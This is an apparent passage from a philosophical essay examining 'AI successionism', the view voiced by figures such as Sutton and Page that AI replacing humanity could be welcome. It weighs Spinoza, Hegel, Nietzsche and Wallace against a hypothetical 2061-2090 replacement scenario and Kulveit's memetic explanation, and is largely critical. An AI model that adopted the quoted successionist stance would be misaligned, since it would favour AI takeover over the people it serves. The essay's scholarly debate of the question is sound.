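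Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, objects that people with such views treat humanity as expendable and yet give it a vital role in the cosmos. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because humanity could be vital until its successor exists and expendable afterwards, like scaffolding for a cathedral. Landymore is more persuasive in asking why playing that role should be a cosmic imperative for anyone, because the role matters only if somebody wants the result.

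Sutton also compares AIs to children, and told Patel that "it's our choice" whether to celebrate them as our offspring or be horrified by them. He found this puzzling himself, because people hold these views so strongly that it's hard to see how they could be a choice.

Patel replied that kinship with our successors does not necessarily make handing over power reassuring. The Nazis were human, and if we knew that the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them, even though they would be our children.

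Sutton may still be right that kinship is partly a choice. A couple who adopt a boy become his parents by deciding to, but whether his conduct deserves celebration depends on what he does. Similarly, whether AIs deserve a welcome depends on what they are like and how they treat people. Parents who think of an AI as their offspring may also have human children, and may want those children to inherit something.

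Sutton's remaining reasons are about humans. He told Patel that the present situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record isn't especially good, so he is open to change. He also warned against feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first. These are reasons to be modest and open-minded. But Patel's example of the Russian under the tsar applies here too, since being unhappy with the present isn't a reason to be pleased with whatever replaces it.

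For a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton answers that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought it would be OK if humans were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. His answer depends entirely on that condition, which concerns value rather than inevitability. Even someone who agreed that humans were holding the universe back could object to the killing, because a better universe afterwards wouldn't mean that the victims had no right to live.

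### Who else welcomes it, and what they welcome

Price called people with such views "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told him that they are few but hold very influential positions. The idea is much older than the name. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and in the 2010s Larry Page, a founder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

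In a recent essay that Teslo discusses, Ginevra Lily Davis calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk used the same word on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026). Musk didn't say what happens to the bootloader afterwards, and on a real computer it usually stays on the disk.

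Others want something less drastic than Faggella's worthy successor. At Faggella's 2025 symposium, Vox's reporter met a biologist who hoped that humans would merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to make it through. Some other guests hoped to upload their minds to computers. The blogger Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably had good aims. Humans would survive but would no longer be in charge.

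In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the usual label for these views obscures an important group. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but want "posthumans" to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Their cheerfulness is therefore a poor guide to how anyone else should feel. A man who expects to live for a million years as an upload is looking forward to his own survival, so he isn't reconciled to any loss, and a neighbour who won't be uploaded has no reason to share his mood.

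### Spinoza on seeing things as necessary

Philosophers have offered better models of how to live with what nobody can change, and Spinoza's is the most direct. In Part V, Proposition 6 of his *Ethics* (1677), he argues that the mind has more power over its emotions the more it understands all things as necessary. He thought that we feel most strongly about a thing when we consider it by itself, without knowing what caused it, and that the feeling weakens once we see the thing as the outcome of an infinite chain of causes.

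He thought experience confirmed this. The pain of losing something good eases as soon as the person sees that nothing could have saved it, and nobody pities babies for being unable to walk, speak or reason. If most people were born fully grown and only a few as babies, he wrote, everyone would pity the babies, because infancy would look like a fault in nature.

The remark about loss is often true. Parents whose child dies of an untreatable disease may find it a relief to learn that no doctor could have helped. But the news mostly eases the torment of wondering what they should have done, and they still miss the child.

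The example of the babies is less convincing. Nagel describes a man whose brain injury left him with the mind of a contented baby. His condition is much like an infant's, yet most people pity him, and they would still pity him if they learned that the injury had been unavoidable. People seem to pity him and not babies because infancy is a normal stage that babies grow out of, which has nothing to do with necessity. In Spinoza's view, the injury was as necessary as infancy is.

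Proposition 6 is hard to apply to replacement in particular, because Spinoza thought *everything* was necessary, including the things we ordinarily call avoidable. If necessity made sorrow about an unavoidable replacement unfitting, sorrow about a murder that the police could easily have stopped would be unfitting too. Richardson's account of regret gives Spinoza some support. On that account, regret represents a better alternative as possible, so regret would always be mistaken if nothing could ever have been different. But someone can believe that replacement is unpreventable without believing that everything is necessary.

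Proposition 6 also applies to pleasant emotions. Understanding that something is necessary should weaken our pride and joy in it as well as our grief. A follower of Spinoza could therefore be calm about replacement, but couldn't cite its necessity as a reason to celebrate.

Spinoza gives people a technique that is probably useful, and it may bring someone in 2061 peace of mind. But it doesn't show that a neighbour who weeps has misunderstood what is happening.

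### Hegel and a world worth affirming

In *The project of reconciliation* (1992), Michael Hardimon argues that the central aim of G. W. F. Hegel's social philosophy was to reconcile people in the nineteenth century to their social world, meaning the family, the state and civil society (roughly, the market and the associations around it). They felt alienated from these institutions, and Hegel wanted to help them overcome this with a theory that showed what the institutions were really like.

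Reconciliation in this sense differs from resignation, since a prisoner can be resigned to his cell without being at home in it. People can be reconciled to their society only if it is a home for them, and if it isn't, telling them that it will never change doesn't make it one. Brooks, in *More than Recognition*, writes that citizens have to be able to see their society as "a world worth being reconciled to", and that this may require social and legal reforms. So Hegel's project can require people to keep working to change their society.

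Brooks's account of poverty in Hegel is closely relevant to life under AI. Hegel feared that a modern economy would produce a "rabble", and many scholars have taken him to mean the very poor. Brooks argues that the rabble are people convinced that society belongs to others and has nothing to do with them, and that they can include the very rich. This is why Hegel didn't think charity from the wealthy would solve the problem. Charity could take away the self-respect that people get from supporting themselves by working.

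Suppose that from 2061 AI systems run the economy and give everyone a generous income, while humanity dwindles peacefully until 2090. People are no longer needed. On Brooks's reading, they could be comfortable and still be as alienated as Hegel's rabble. To be reconciled, they would need some real part in how their society works, perhaps in deciding what the successors inherit. The fact that replacement was coming wouldn't settle whether they had such a part, which would depend on how the AIs and the remaining governments behaved.

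Even if people were at home in those last decades, and so reconciled to the society they lived in, it doesn't follow that they would be reconciled to its end. A family can be happy in a house and still be heartbroken that the sea is going to take it.

### Nietzsche's love of fate

Friedrich Nietzsche comes closest to saying that we should welcome whatever is bound to happen. In *The Gay Science* (1882) he resolved to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful, and called this *amor fati*, the love of fate. Later, in *Ecce Homo*, he described human greatness as wanting nothing to be different, in the past, the future or all eternity, and as loving what is necessary rather than merely enduring it.

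Nietzsche's ideal is one of character. He admired people strong enough to say yes to their whole lives, including the illness and loneliness that filled much of his own. He wasn't arguing that illness is good for people or that those who hate it are mistaken. His ideal therefore shows at most that someone could love a future in which AI replaces humans, and that loving it might take unusual strength.

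Whether it is admirable to love fate depends greatly on whose fate it is. A woman who comes to love her own life, including her cancer, may be admirable, but a man who loves the fact that his neighbour has cancer is not. An AI developer who embraces replacement as fate is more like the man, because he embraces it on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it.

A lover of fate also cannot tell protesters to give up, because someone who loves everything that happens must love the protesters' marches, letters and grief too. If people discovered that replacement was avoidable after all, the lover of fate would have to love that discovery as well.

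### Wallace on affirming the regrettable

R. Jay Wallace developed a more cautious view in *The View from Here* (2013). He uses Derek Parfit's example of a girl who has a baby at fourteen. She should have waited, because she could have given a later child a much better start. But once she loves her son, she can't wish on balance that she had waited, because he would then never have existed. Wallace thinks that people who affirm something unconditionally are committed to affirming whatever it depended on, even if that was wrong or terrible.

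Affirming the decision doesn't justify it. The girl was wrong to have a baby so young, and she can say so while being glad she did. Wallace didn't find this especially comforting, because he thought many of us live good lives that depend on social injustice, and that our attachment to those lives commits us to affirming things that don't deserve to be affirmed.

Wallace's argument does apply to some people who would live through an unavoidable replacement. Suppose governments give up control of AI in 2060, two people meet at a protest against those governments in 2065, and their daughter is born in 2070. Without the governments' decision, her parents would never have met and she wouldn't have been born. If she affirms her life unconditionally, on his view she can't wish on balance that the governments had decided otherwise. Her parents can't either, if they love her unconditionally.

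But her life depended on the decision in 2060, not on what happens in 2090. She can consistently wish that the governments had done exactly what they did and that humanity had somehow survived. She can also still condemn the ministers. Wallace's argument gives her grandparents, who had full lives before 2060, no reason to affirm any of it.

### Who would be left to be reconciled

Reconciliation usually comes after a loss. A widower or a defeated country has years to get used to what happened. Once replacement is complete, no humans will be left to reconcile themselves to it, so people would have to do so beforehand, as the woman with cancer has to be reconciled to her death while she is alive. She may take comfort from knowing that her daughters will remember her. The last humans could have that comfort only if they thought of the successors somewhat as she thinks of her daughters. On this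 point, Sutton's talk of offspring does describe something people might reasonably hope for.

On Wallace's view, successors who love their lives are committed to affirming the end of humanity if their lives depended on it. But they would be just as glad to exist if their predecessors had killed everyone as if we had made way for them, so their gladness is a poor reason to welcome them now. Most people alive today probably have ancestors who met because of some war or famine, and being glad to exist doesn't make them think the war or famine was good. The successors' gladness would show that their lives were worth living, which is evidence about how good the future is for them, but it couldn't reconcile anyone who had died in 2090 to being replaced.

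### Kulveit's explanation

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit hypothesized that the idea of welcoming AI successors spreads because it relieves distress. Most people who build AI have heard the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, yet they keep building it, and nearly everyone wants to see themselves as good. It is also sad to imagine AI making human achievements obsolete, and dreadful to imagine extinction. These fears conflict with the expectation, learned over the last few centuries, that technology makes life better. Believing that replacement is good, noble or destined removes all these tensions.

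Kulveit thinks culture works like a search process. People constantly remix old ideas, and the mixtures that relieve a widespread tension tend to catch on whether or not they are true. He notes that other beliefs could also relieve the tension for people who build AI, such as the belief that it's better for the good guys to build it first.

The obvious objection is that a belief's origin doesn't show that it is false. Someone may believe in an afterlife because they fear death, and still be right. Kulveit said from the start that he was setting aside whether these views are true, although he also said that he considers them false and dangerous. One reader commented that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread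 of ideas about AI doom.

His hypothesis can still affect how much weight we should give the views it explains. If people near AI development would be drawn to the idea of a worthy successor even if it were false, then the fact that many of them accept it is weak evidence that it's true. But this doesn't weaken their arguments. The strength of Shiller's case for artificial replacement, for instance, depends on its premises, not on his state of mind when he wrote it.

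The hypothesis is also hard to test. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to advanced AI, and Lanier's and Teslo's stories about researchers fit that. But those people have also spent the most time thinking about the subject, so many other explanations would also fit their unusual views. A better test might compare researchers who do similar work but differ in how dangerous they think it is. If Kulveit is right, then among those who keep doing the work, the most frightened should be the most tempted to believe that the successors will deserve the world.

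He advised his readers to pause over any surprisingly elegant way of resolving the tension, especially one that casts them as heroic. This is sensible advice for a developer who has just come to believe that his job is the next stage of the universe, and for the engineer who resigned in 2061.
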